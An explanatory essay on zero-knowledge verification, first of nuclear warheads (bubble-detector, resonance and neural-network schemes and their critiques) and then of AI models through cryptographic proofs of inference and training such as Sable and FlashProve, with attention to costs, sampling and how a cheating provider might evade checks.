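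1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. Both sides escort it to the inspection facility in a sealed container, along with the items for inspection.
2. The two sides agree on N_max, the number of bubbles that a detector would collect if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the detectors should go.
4. The prover works out the reference item's radiograph for that arrangement and, in private, preloads two arrays of detectors with its complement. Where the radiograph would add few bubbles, the prover puts in many, so that the two add up to N_max. It hides the preloads under opaque covers.
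5. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference item and which behind the test item.
6. Both items get the same dose of neutrons, which each side monitors.
7. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the items match, every detector shows N_max, give or take some noise.

The inspector can never see the radiograph. In the 2014 simulations, N_max was 5,000. If the prover expects 1,800 bubbles in a detector behind a dense part of the warhead, the prover preloads that detector with 3,200, and a genuine item brings the total to 5,000.

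Neutrons arrive at random, so the total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here that is √5,000, or about 71 bubbles, so roughly 95 per cent of detectors should finish between 4,861 and 5,139. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 2,000 bubbles instead of 1,800, the expected total rises to 5,200, which is 2.8 standard deviations too high. One detector might reach that by chance about once in 430 tries, but a patch of neighbouring detectors would not. With N_max = 1,000, the same fake would raise the total by only 1.3 standard deviations, so a larger count makes the test more sensitive.

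The noise could reveal the secret even if the average did not. If the prover preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the other 1,800 would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of 42 instead of 71. An inspector with enough readings could infer the 1,800 from that. The preload therefore has to be random too. The prover creates it by exposing the bare detector to neutrons. Since the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, the total has a standard deviation of 71 whatever the warhead looks like. The inspector could have generated such numbers with a program on a laptop, and that program is the simulator that zero knowledge requires.

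Soundness comes from the inspector's choice in step 5. A prover with one fake could preload one array to suit the fake and the other to suit the reference item. Half the time, the inspector will pair each array with the wrong item, and both images will come out uneven. With fresh arrays each time, the prover goes undetected through five rounds with probability (1/2)⁵, or 3.1 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in slides also titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth; the exact figure for the fifth is 96.9 per cent.

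Testing many items at once is more efficient. Suppose the prover presents 25 warheads and a reference item, and the inspector randomly assigns 26 preloads to them. If one warhead is fake, the prover escapes detection only if the one preload made for the fake lands on it. The chance of that is 1 in 26, so the inspector catches the cheating with 96 per cent probability in a single pass. The odds are the same if all 25 warheads are fake, because the single honest preload must then land on the reference item. For any number of fakes in between, detection is more likely. With 13 fakes, there are more than ten million ways to assign the two kinds of preload, and only one hides the fakes.

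These odds hold only if the test reveals every mismatch. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) allow for a probability β that noise hides a mismatch. With n items, a cheater's best chance of escaping detection is then about 1/n + (1 − 1/n)β. For ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19 per cent, which they think may be low enough to deter cheating. Further rounds would reduce it.

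The cryptographers Fisch, Freund and Naor made the first attempt at a formal theory of such proofs in 2014. Their approach, as Philippe and colleagues describe it in the protocol paper, divides a protocol into a logical layer and a physical layer. The physical layer contains every operation on real objects, such as exposing a detector. The cryptographers replace each of these operations with an idealised computation, which gives a "hybrid world" where they can prove zero knowledge in the usual way. The result carries over to the real inspection if the basic physical assumptions hold and the protocol is universally composable, meaning that it keeps its properties when it runs as part of a larger system.

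Philippe and colleagues adapt perfect and statistical zero knowledge to physical objects by comparing what the inspector would observe for different secret designs that all make the claim true. The statistical version is more realistic, because no two manufactured objects are quite the same. In the bubble protocol, the inspector observes Poisson-distributed counts with a mean of 5,000, whatever the design. The proof depends on physical assumptions, such as the assumption that two significantly different objects cannot produce the same radiographs at every angle and neutron energy. Digital proofs similarly depend on assumptions about hash functions.

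### From simulations to experiments

The early tests were computer simulations of a British Test Object, a set of concentric rings that contains no nuclear material and that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. In one simulation, Glaser and Goldston removed 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, and the gap was clear in the bubble counts. In an earlier simulation, lead rings replaced all the tungsten. Readings from about 65 detectors were enough to catch this fake more than 99 per cent of the time, using a test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine items.

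Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the bubbles, for an N_max of 1,191. They tested one matching item and four fakes:

| Item under the hood | Total deviation from N_max (about 7 expected for a match) | Probability of so large a deviation from noise alone |
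|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| Cubes swapped left to right | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 18 | 0.013 |

The method worked, although the subtlest fake gave a borderline result that would have needed a retest. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

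Vavrek and colleagues point out that the original protocol might accept a well-chosen isotopic hoax, because fast neutrons pass through different isotopes in much the same way. The Princeton group proposed adding a second measurement with slower neutrons, which split some isotopes much more readily than others. In the group's simulations, this second measurement distinguished a sphere of 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from one of 81.2 per cent.

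Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed checking a warhead's isotopes in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Their method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at a few exact energies that differ for each isotope. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the prover. The more uranium the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays at uranium's energies reach the foil, and the fewer the foil re-emits. The inspector sees only the foil's emissions, which depend on both the warhead and the foil, and compares them with those measured when the reference item is in the beam. According to MIT News, the group tested the idea on a simulated Soviet warhead, with a pair of measurements lasting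 21 seconds each.

Vavrek and colleagues tested the method with real gamma rays. They sandwiched 3 millimetres of depleted uranium between plastic plates that stood in for explosives. For the hoax, they replaced the uranium with lead sheets that matched its mass per unit area to better than 1 per cent. They made seven measurements on five objects in all, including a thicker object and a partial hoax with half the uranium replaced. They concluded that the method can distinguish genuine objects from hoaxes with high confidence in realistic measurement times.

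The fourth study, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019), used slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. The neutrons flew about 15 metres to a detector, and their flight times revealed their energies. The reference item was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, metals that stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. A filter behind it contained the same metals, but the inspector would not know the filter's exact composition.

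Measurements of about five minutes were enough to expose cylinders with the wrong proportions of metal. A box with the right proportions passed when it faced the beam squarely (p = 0.42) but failed when turned 45 and 90 degrees. A genuine copy passed at all three angles. In a real inspection, the angles would be random. The prover would change the filter for each angle because several views through the same filter might let the inspector work out the object's shape.

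Engel and Danagoulian acknowledge limits to their method. Two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would look the same from every angle, unless the inspector also shifted them sideways. High explosive blocks most slow neutrons, so the prover would first have to take the warhead apart and present the bare plutonium core. They also say that they do not claim a zero-knowledge proof, as do Vavrek and colleagues about their own method. In both methods, the inspector sees a whole spectrum that depends partly on the secret, and must not be able to separate the warhead's contribution from that of the foil or filter. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter with 1.8 kilograms of plutonium would leave the core's possible mass anywhere between zero and well over the amount needed for a bomb. That hides most of the important information, but it is a weaker guarantee than a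 flat count.

So the Princeton design leaks less, and the MIT designs are harder to fool. Nobody in these four studies tested an actual warhead.

### A neural network in place of the reference warhead

All these methods need a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes replacing it with a trained neural network. A neutron source makes the uranium in the warhead undergo fission, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall to an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the prover plugs 60 per cent of them in a secret pattern, which scrambles the image. The two sides would jointly train the network on simulated readings from real and fake warheads, and it would then classify each new reading as real or fake.

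The work is a simulation, and Lyu and colleagues report no error rate for the network. They also chose an easier question, whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. They want the network to accept loose pieces of metal with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, because that would suggest its answer doesn't depend on the warhead's design. An inspector would therefore learn that weapons-grade uranium is present but not whether it is part of a weapon, which might be enough for some treaties.

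Without the reference item, both governments would also have to trust a trained network, the simulations it learned from, and the computer it runs on. Bubble detectors were meant to avoid this problem. The scheme uses the language of zero-knowledge protocols, but it is effectively a small machine verifier.

### The empty-container objection

In September 2014, soon after the *Nature* paper appeared, a panel met to examine it at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons for the US government. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) presents the panel's findings. The panel liked the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors, which gives the inspector a real part in a measurement that the prover otherwise controls, but found that the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly".

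The panel's main objection was that the protocol shows only that the items are alike. A set of empty containers would also match. The inspector therefore needs at least one item that is certainly a warhead, which the protocol can't provide. The usual answer is to take one from a missile on active duty during a surprise visit, since a state would be unlikely to rely on fakes for its defense. The panel replied that a state might have planted a fake there for inspectors to select.

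The panel suggested picking several warheads at random from a large missile field and using the protocol to show that they are all alike. Suppose a state had put fakes on a tenth of its missiles and the inspector picked five. The chance that all five were fakes would be 1 in 100,000, while the chance of a mixture, which would fail the test, would be 41 per cent. To cheat reliably, the state would have to disarm most of its missile force. I have found no comparable solution to the next difficulty, which is that the reference item must be present at every later inspection.

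Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues stress in their companion paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, how hard it would be to keep a warhead under trusted guard between inspections, possibly for years. Laboratories have practised with seals that contain randomly scattered reflective particles, whose pattern nobody can reproduce after breaking the seal. Vavrek and colleagues still call the authenticity of the reference item an open question, and say that answering it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

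The panel also asked how the inspector could know that a measurement had taken place. If the prover preloaded every detector to N_max and presented empty containers, the counts would come out flat. The panel proposed letting the inspector bring an object that ought to fail, though a failed test could expose the preload. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues have the inspector take some of the detectors home to test and re-expose others after the inspection, which is possible because pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets. For electronic equipment, Engel and Danagoulian propose a version of the marble trick in which the prover does the choosing. The inspector supplies n identical sets, and the prover dismantles all but two. An inspector who had rigged two sets would get both through with probability 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten sets.

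The count is flat when the items match, but the most awkward problem is that a failed test reveals part of the preload and so part of the design. A cheating prover arguably deserves this, and the prospect may deter cheating. But an honest prover could also reveal design information by accident. If the neutron source failed to fire, the inspector would see the entire preload. If a warhead stood slightly out of line, its internal edges would appear in the image.

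Smaller errors could leak information slowly. Suppose a slight misalignment always adds 10 bubbles to one detector. Nobody would notice this in a single count, which has a standard deviation of 71. But the average of 400 inspections has a standard deviation of 3.5, so the extra 10 bubbles would stand out.

Both sides proposed shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector would learn that some readings were off but not which positions they came from. Glaser and Goldston also suggested a physical commitment, in which the inspector photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped while the prover examines the detectors in private. If the detectors contain no secrets, the prover releases them and the inspector checks them against the developed film. Marleau and colleagues had already noted that in any such scheme, a prover who may withhold results can also withhold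 the ones that would expose a fake.

Other objections are mostly political. A prover might fail a test on purpose, and the panel gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. The two sides may also need to convince other countries that they are not colluding, which an interactive proof cannot do. Each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so a hundred rounds would be impractical. When Princeton University (2016) announced the 2016 experiment, it listed three unresolved problems: confirming the reference warhead, trusting the preloads and working safely around real weapons.

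### What changes when the object is a file

Several of these difficulties disappear for software, because files can be compared exactly. Two warheads of the same design differ slightly in age and machining, so inspectors have to agree on tolerances and accept false alarms. With model weights, they can compare hashes to check whether two copies are identical. However, even a harmless change, such as rounding the weights to save memory, produces a different hash, so the prover then needs a new commitment. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the physical protocols often depend on specialised hardware and limited one-time measurements, whereas a computer can repeat a digital check as often as needed.

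Accidental leaks are also easier to prevent. A company can run the public checker on its own proof before sending it, and withhold the proof if it fails. This removes the need for undeveloped film, although a badly designed proof could pass the check and still leak information.

The greatest advantage of software over warheads is that an ordinary cryptographic commitment can replace the reference item. The Sandia panel wondered whether any protocol could compare today's warheads with a reference that the inspector had authenticated years earlier and that was no longer in the room. With software, once an inspector has the hash of the model that passed the tests, the prover can show at any later date that it is using the same weights, and nobody needs to guard the model itself. The inspector can also have the committed model tested directly, which a test ban rules out for warheads.

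The empty-container objection still applies to records of past events, because a company can commit to an invented training history and prove that it is internally consistent. In a warhead inspection, the neutrons pass through the object itself and the inspector can monitor the beam. A digital proof instead takes its inputs from the prover, so it does not by itself show that they describe what happened on any particular chips.

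Hidden copies are a bigger problem for AI models than for warheads, because software is easy to copy. Glaser and Goldston distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, meaning that no hidden warheads exist, and their protocol checks only correctness. But a hidden warhead requires plutonium and somebody to build it, and dismantling a declared one leaves the state with one fewer. By contrast, all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 fit on a single hard drive at one byte per weight. A company could delete the model in front of an inspector, prove that the deleted file matched the commitment, and still have another copy elsewhere.

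## Proving which model produced an output

A company can use a proof of inference to show that a committed model computed a given output from a given input, though it can't prove that it has no hidden copy of a model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on one system for such proofs, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the model's weights and r is a random seed that settles the choice when several next words are plausible. The inspector has x, y and the commitment to W, while the company keeps the weights.

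Proofs of inference are best suited to checking the rule that companies may serve only evaluated models. The company would prove that the answers its users received came from weights with the same commitment as the model that passed the tests.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also presents these proofs as one tool for checking limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the example of a regulator confirming that a data centre's chips are serving a model and not training one. A proof of inference is only part of such a check. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the proven statement is about possessing a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip.) Other chips could produce the answers and the proofs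 while the declared chips trained a new model. Genuine inference can also be part of training, since in reinforcement learning a model generates a lot of text and then learns from its more successful attempts.

### From decimals to whole numbers

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

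On a GPU, the order can change with the number of requests it is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its highest-scoring token. One changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so most systems first convert the model to whole numbers. Sable converts each weight to an integer from −127 to 127, with a scale shared with other weights. At a scale of 1/256, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 32, which stands for 0.125. Adding products of integers gives the same exact total in any order, and a fixed rule then rounds the total.

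The integers must also stay small enough for the field. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.13 billion. If a total could exceed the prime, two different totals might leave the same remainder, and the prover could substitute one for the other. Sable's largest sums in a linear layer add 32,768 products of at most 127 × 127 each, so they total at most about 529 million, which is below the prime.

The integer model differs slightly from the original. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights, and found that the two versions had the same top-scoring token at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the integer version scored 81.8 per cent and the original 83.2 per cent. The loss of ability is small, but a company that serves the integer version should have that version evaluated too.

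### One pass through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, uses 5,120 numbers per token and 64 layers. Each layer has two stages. The first, called attention, updates each token's list using information from the lists of earlier tokens. The second processes each list separately with a small network. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that might come next. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

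Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which the prover handles with sumcheck. Take the earlier example, in which A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each table has its own polynomial, in which 0 and 1 stand for the first and second row or column:

- A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
- B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

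If C is the true product, then C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y) for every x and y. The inspector picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The left side is 100, and the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, also 100. If the prover changed the 50 in C to 51, the left side would be 106, which is 5 modulo 101.

When the right side has 5,120 terms instead of two, the inspector would not want to add them up. Sumcheck takes 13 rounds to replace the sum with a check at a single random value of k. The small example needs only one round. The prover sends 40 + 18X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 100, and the inspector picks k = 4. The prover then has to show only that A(2, 4) is 9 and B(4, 3) is 16.

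Here B holds the model's weights, so the prover opens the commitment to them at that one point. A holds the input to this step, which is the output of the previous step, so the prover must next prove the claim about A. The proof therefore runs backwards through the model, from the scores for the next token to the prompt, which the inspector already has.

Some steps, such as the exponentials in attention and the fixed nonlinear function in the small networks, are not sums of products and are awkward to write as equations. The designers therefore compute the output for every allowed input in advance and put the input-output pairs in a public table. A lookup argument then proves that every pair the prover used is in the table.

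Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which turns each value v into the fraction 1/(Z − v). Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4 twice and 9 once. The prover declares these counts. The sum over the looked-up values and the sum over the table entries, weighted by the counts, then both equal 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9). An invented value of 5 would add 1/(Z − 5) to the first sum, which no table entry can match, so the two sums would almost certainly differ at a random Z. For tables of pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number using a random multiplier.

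LogUp can miss an invented value when the field is small. If a prover used the same invented value, say 5, exactly p times, where p is the field's prime, its fractions would add up to p/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo p. This could happen in Sable, because a proof covering 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, some fifty times the prime. Sable therefore divides the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

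Finally, the prover shows that the reply follows from the scores. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, this means proving that no other token scored higher. The prover needs only one forward pass for a finished reply, because a transformer can process every position of a known text at once.

### The falling cost

Early systems handled image classifiers. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a 2024 conference submission, presented the first practical method for models large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ZKML (2024) translated models into the circuits of a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck with lookups designed for language models, and proved a pass over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the proving time for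 GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML.

In 2026 several groups moved on to whole replies and larger models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every generated token, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and up to 1,855 when it splits the work among machines. NANOZK proves a model's computation layer by layer. According to dcolley's informal survey, *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), checking a layer takes 24 milliseconds, and the proofs are about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, a general tool for proving machine-learning models. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds zkSNARKs for language models from modules. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable launched a prover in August for texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

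The table gives approximate speeds from the developers' own figures. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and precision.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | Server without a GPU |
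| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 65 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 GPU |

Proving is still much slower than inference. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips have special circuits for low-precision multiplication, which provers could hardly use until recently, and that a prover must also commit to every intermediate value. At the AViD workshop, ZKML's first author, Bing-Jyue Chen, described how the gap had narrowed over two years. The workshop's report calls real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years.

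### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, is the largest demonstration so far. Researchers at Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and published the code along with a computer-checked proof of the protocol. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the model, about 17 billion weights. The prover's work depends mostly on those 17 billion, so FlashProve can handle a far larger model than competing systems can.

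The protocol has two phases. In the first, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and clients download 6.5 MB for this commitment. In the second, the provider proves individual requests, usually some time after answering them. The weights would not fit on one GPU, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them a layer at a time. Loading them for many requests at once is much more efficient. Razzaq gives speeds of 17 tokens per second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24, which takes almost four minutes.

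Each commitment covers a limited number of requests. Sable, which is not zero-knowledge, shows why a limit might be needed. Each Sable proof opens a few random positions in the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, enough to keep one H100 busy for almost five years. A large service with a thousand such GPUs would reach that limit in two days. It would then have to commit again, and the inspector would need evidence that the weights were still the same.

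*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, so anyone with an ordinary computer could check a proof.

The prover has to do much more computation. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running Maverick with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. To prove every output, a provider would need at least 70 GPUs generating proofs for each GPU answering users. Song describes the baseline as the time for processing a prompt, which usually takes less GPU time per token than generating a reply, so the ratio might be lower for a service that generates long replies.

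Solberg, whose Sable is a competitor, describes several limits that matter for an inspector:

- Context length: the prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the length. In Sable it makes up about half the work at 16,384 tokens.
- Quantisation: FlashProve uses an integer version of a third-party release that stores each weight in 4 bits. Its top-scoring token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The team did not test how well the integer version performs on tasks.
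- Decoding: FlashProve checks greedy choices but not random sampling, which most chatbots use. It also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete shorter reply.
- Tokens per proof: by default, a proof checks only one output token, the greedy choice that follows the text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice.

The last of these affects how to read the headline speed of 110 tokens per second, which counts all the tokens the prover processes, most of them context. Under the default policy, a batch of 24 proofs certifies 24 output tokens in almost four minutes, or about one every nine seconds. A 500-token reply would need 500 proofs and take over an hour.

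The looser standard is probably unavoidable if the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model. Each token has a 6.8 per cent chance of disagreement, so if tokens are independent, an honest 100-token reply would match the integer model throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. But a standard loose enough to accept honest replies also accepts some tokens that the committed model would not have picked. The provider could instead serve the integer model itself, as Sable requires. Solberg's program for serving the integer model generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user, and 79 per cent as fast for 32 users at once.

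Song objects to all integer stand-ins because an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. These failures also depend on numbers inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide, so an inspector who saw enough failures could learn something about those numbers.

### Cheaper checks and whom they trust

The obvious alternative to a zero-knowledge proof is re-execution, in which the inspector runs the same model on the same prompt and compares the results. This takes roughly as much compute as ordinary inference, rather than 72 times as much. Floating-point differences complicate the comparison, but researchers have found ways to work around them.

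TOPLOC, a method from 2025, has the provider record a compact fingerprint of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The inspector recomputes the activations and accepts small deviations. DiFR and FSSL, also from 2025, fix the random seed, so that a second run of the same model should nearly always pick the same tokens. FSSL was meant to stop a thief from smuggling a model's weights out through a server's replies.

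Song observes that these methods work well when the inspector has the weights, the full text and the seed. A company would not give a foreign inspector its weights, so the second run would have to happen on a sealed computer that both sides trust. Such a computer, like an information barrier for warheads, would be much easier to trust than a machine verifier, but both governments would still have to make sure its hardware had no back door.

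Other methods require trust in the hardware or in one of the parties running the model. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, with little overhead, but the inspector must then rely on the manufacturer's secret keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. For a Chinese inspector, the manufacturer would probably be American. In refereed schemes, several parties run the model, and a referee settles any disagreement by checking the step where their computations diverge. At least one party with the weights must be honest.

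Several schemes reduce the computation needed by keeping only part of the cryptography. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses secure computation, which lets parties compute on data they cannot read, to compare fingerprints of the model's output scores. For a model with 7 billion weights, this was about fifteen times faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it does not give the same guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along a few randomly chosen paths through the network, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. A single check may miss a small forgery, so the method suits a provider who faces repeated audits.

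FlashProve-Next, which is Song's project and has no connection with Anthropic, leaves the floating-point model unchanged. It proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation and allows each a margin for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch companies that cut costs by secretly using a cheaper model, which gets nearly every block wrong. A state that altered only a few words in an important answer would be unlikely to be caught. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6, and Song has made complete proofs only for small models so far.

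For an AI agreement, re-execution on trusted hardware seems better if the two sides can agree on the hardware, because it takes far less computation and can already handle long texts. Proofs of inference are worth the extra computation when the two sides can't agree.

### Proving one request in a thousand

A provider can reduce the computation spent on proofs by proving only a sample of its replies. Suppose it puts all of a week's requests and replies under one Merkle root and sends the root to the inspector, who then picks one request in 1,000 at random. At 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, the proofs add 72/1,000, or about 7 per cent, to the GPU time. The provider has to send the root before the inspector chooses, or it could answer the chosen requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

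If 1 per cent of the committed outputs are false, an inspector who asks for proofs of n randomly chosen outputs has a 0.99ⁿ chance of missing every false one. The inspector therefore needs 459 proofs for a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If one request in 1,000 is proved, reaching that number would take 459,000 requests. At FlashProve's speed, generating the proofs would take little more than an hour on one H100. The proofs would total 8.6 GB and take about two hours to check. The calculation does not cover requests that the provider never committed.

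Rare violations are much harder to catch. If one output in 10,000 is false, the inspector needs about 46,000 proofs for the same confidence, and a single false answer has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being selected. Sampling therefore works well for enforcing a rule against routinely serving an untested model, but works poorly against a state that needs such a model for one important task.

The inspector should also make the random choice in person or use a public lottery that nobody can influence. If a hash of the Merkle root determined the sample, a cheating provider could retry in private until the sample missed every false output. With 1 per cent false outputs and 459 proofs, about one attempt in 100 would succeed. Song's target is a total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would take about 7,200 proofs at the same rate of false outputs.

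All these figures assume that each proof checks a whole output, but under FlashProve's default policy each proof checks only one token. If a provider tampers with 1 per cent of its outputs and changes 10 of the 500 tokens in each, one token in 5,000 is false, and the inspector needs about 23,000 one-token proofs instead of 459.

Sampling also exposes the conversations of users whose requests are selected. Sable's checker needs the exact prompt and reply, including any hidden instructions that the company adds to the prompt. Inspectors could avoid reading users' conversations by sending their own questions, but a provider that recognised an inspector's question could answer it with the approved model and use another for everyone else.

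## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training shows that committed weights resulted from a committed training procedure and dataset. An inspector needs to know where the weights came from to enforce a compute cap or a ban on certain training data, but a proof of inference shows only that finished weights produced an answer.

Training is a long series of small corrections. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. One example in the training data has the input 2 and the correct output 10. A training step then has three parts:

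1. Forward pass: the model predicts 3 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low.
2. Backward pass: the trainer calculates how the error would change if the weight changed. If the measure of error is half the squared difference, this slope, called the gradient, is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8.
3. Update: the trainer moves the weight a little way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, it goes from 3 to 3.8.

The next step starts from 3.8 and, with the same example, takes the weight to 4.28. The right answer is 5.

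### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Each training step of a large model has the same three parts, but with hundreds of billions of weights and a batch of many documents. A full run takes from about a hundred thousand to several million steps. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. The rule of thumb for training compute therefore counts six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

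The update is also more complicated than in the example. Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. The prover must therefore account for three numbers per weight, and for divisions and square roots, which are awkward to write as equations. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists gradients, optimiser state and the random choice of training examples as the main things that make these proofs larger.

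A prover can commit to a finished model's weights once and reuse that commitment for many requests, but during training the weights change at every step. At FlashProve's speed, committing 100,000 times to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would take more than seven years.

Each step also depends on the one before, so a single false step affects everything after it. But once the records of the run exist, the prover doesn't have to work in order, and many machines can prove different steps at the same time. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for deep learning, combined the proofs of different layers and steps in this way.

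Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference. Thousands of chips add up their gradients in an order that can depend on small differences in timing, and the order affects the rounding. Each training step builds on the weights from the previous one, so two honest runs of the same program can end with different weights. Converting to whole numbers also helps less in training. A company can serve the integer version of a finished model, but if it trained the model in floating point, a proof about an integer training run would describe a run that never took place. The company would have to train in integers from the beginning, or the prover would have to handle floating-point numbers directly.

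### From spot checks to full proofs

Researchers first looked for ways to check training without proving all of it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced each snapshot.

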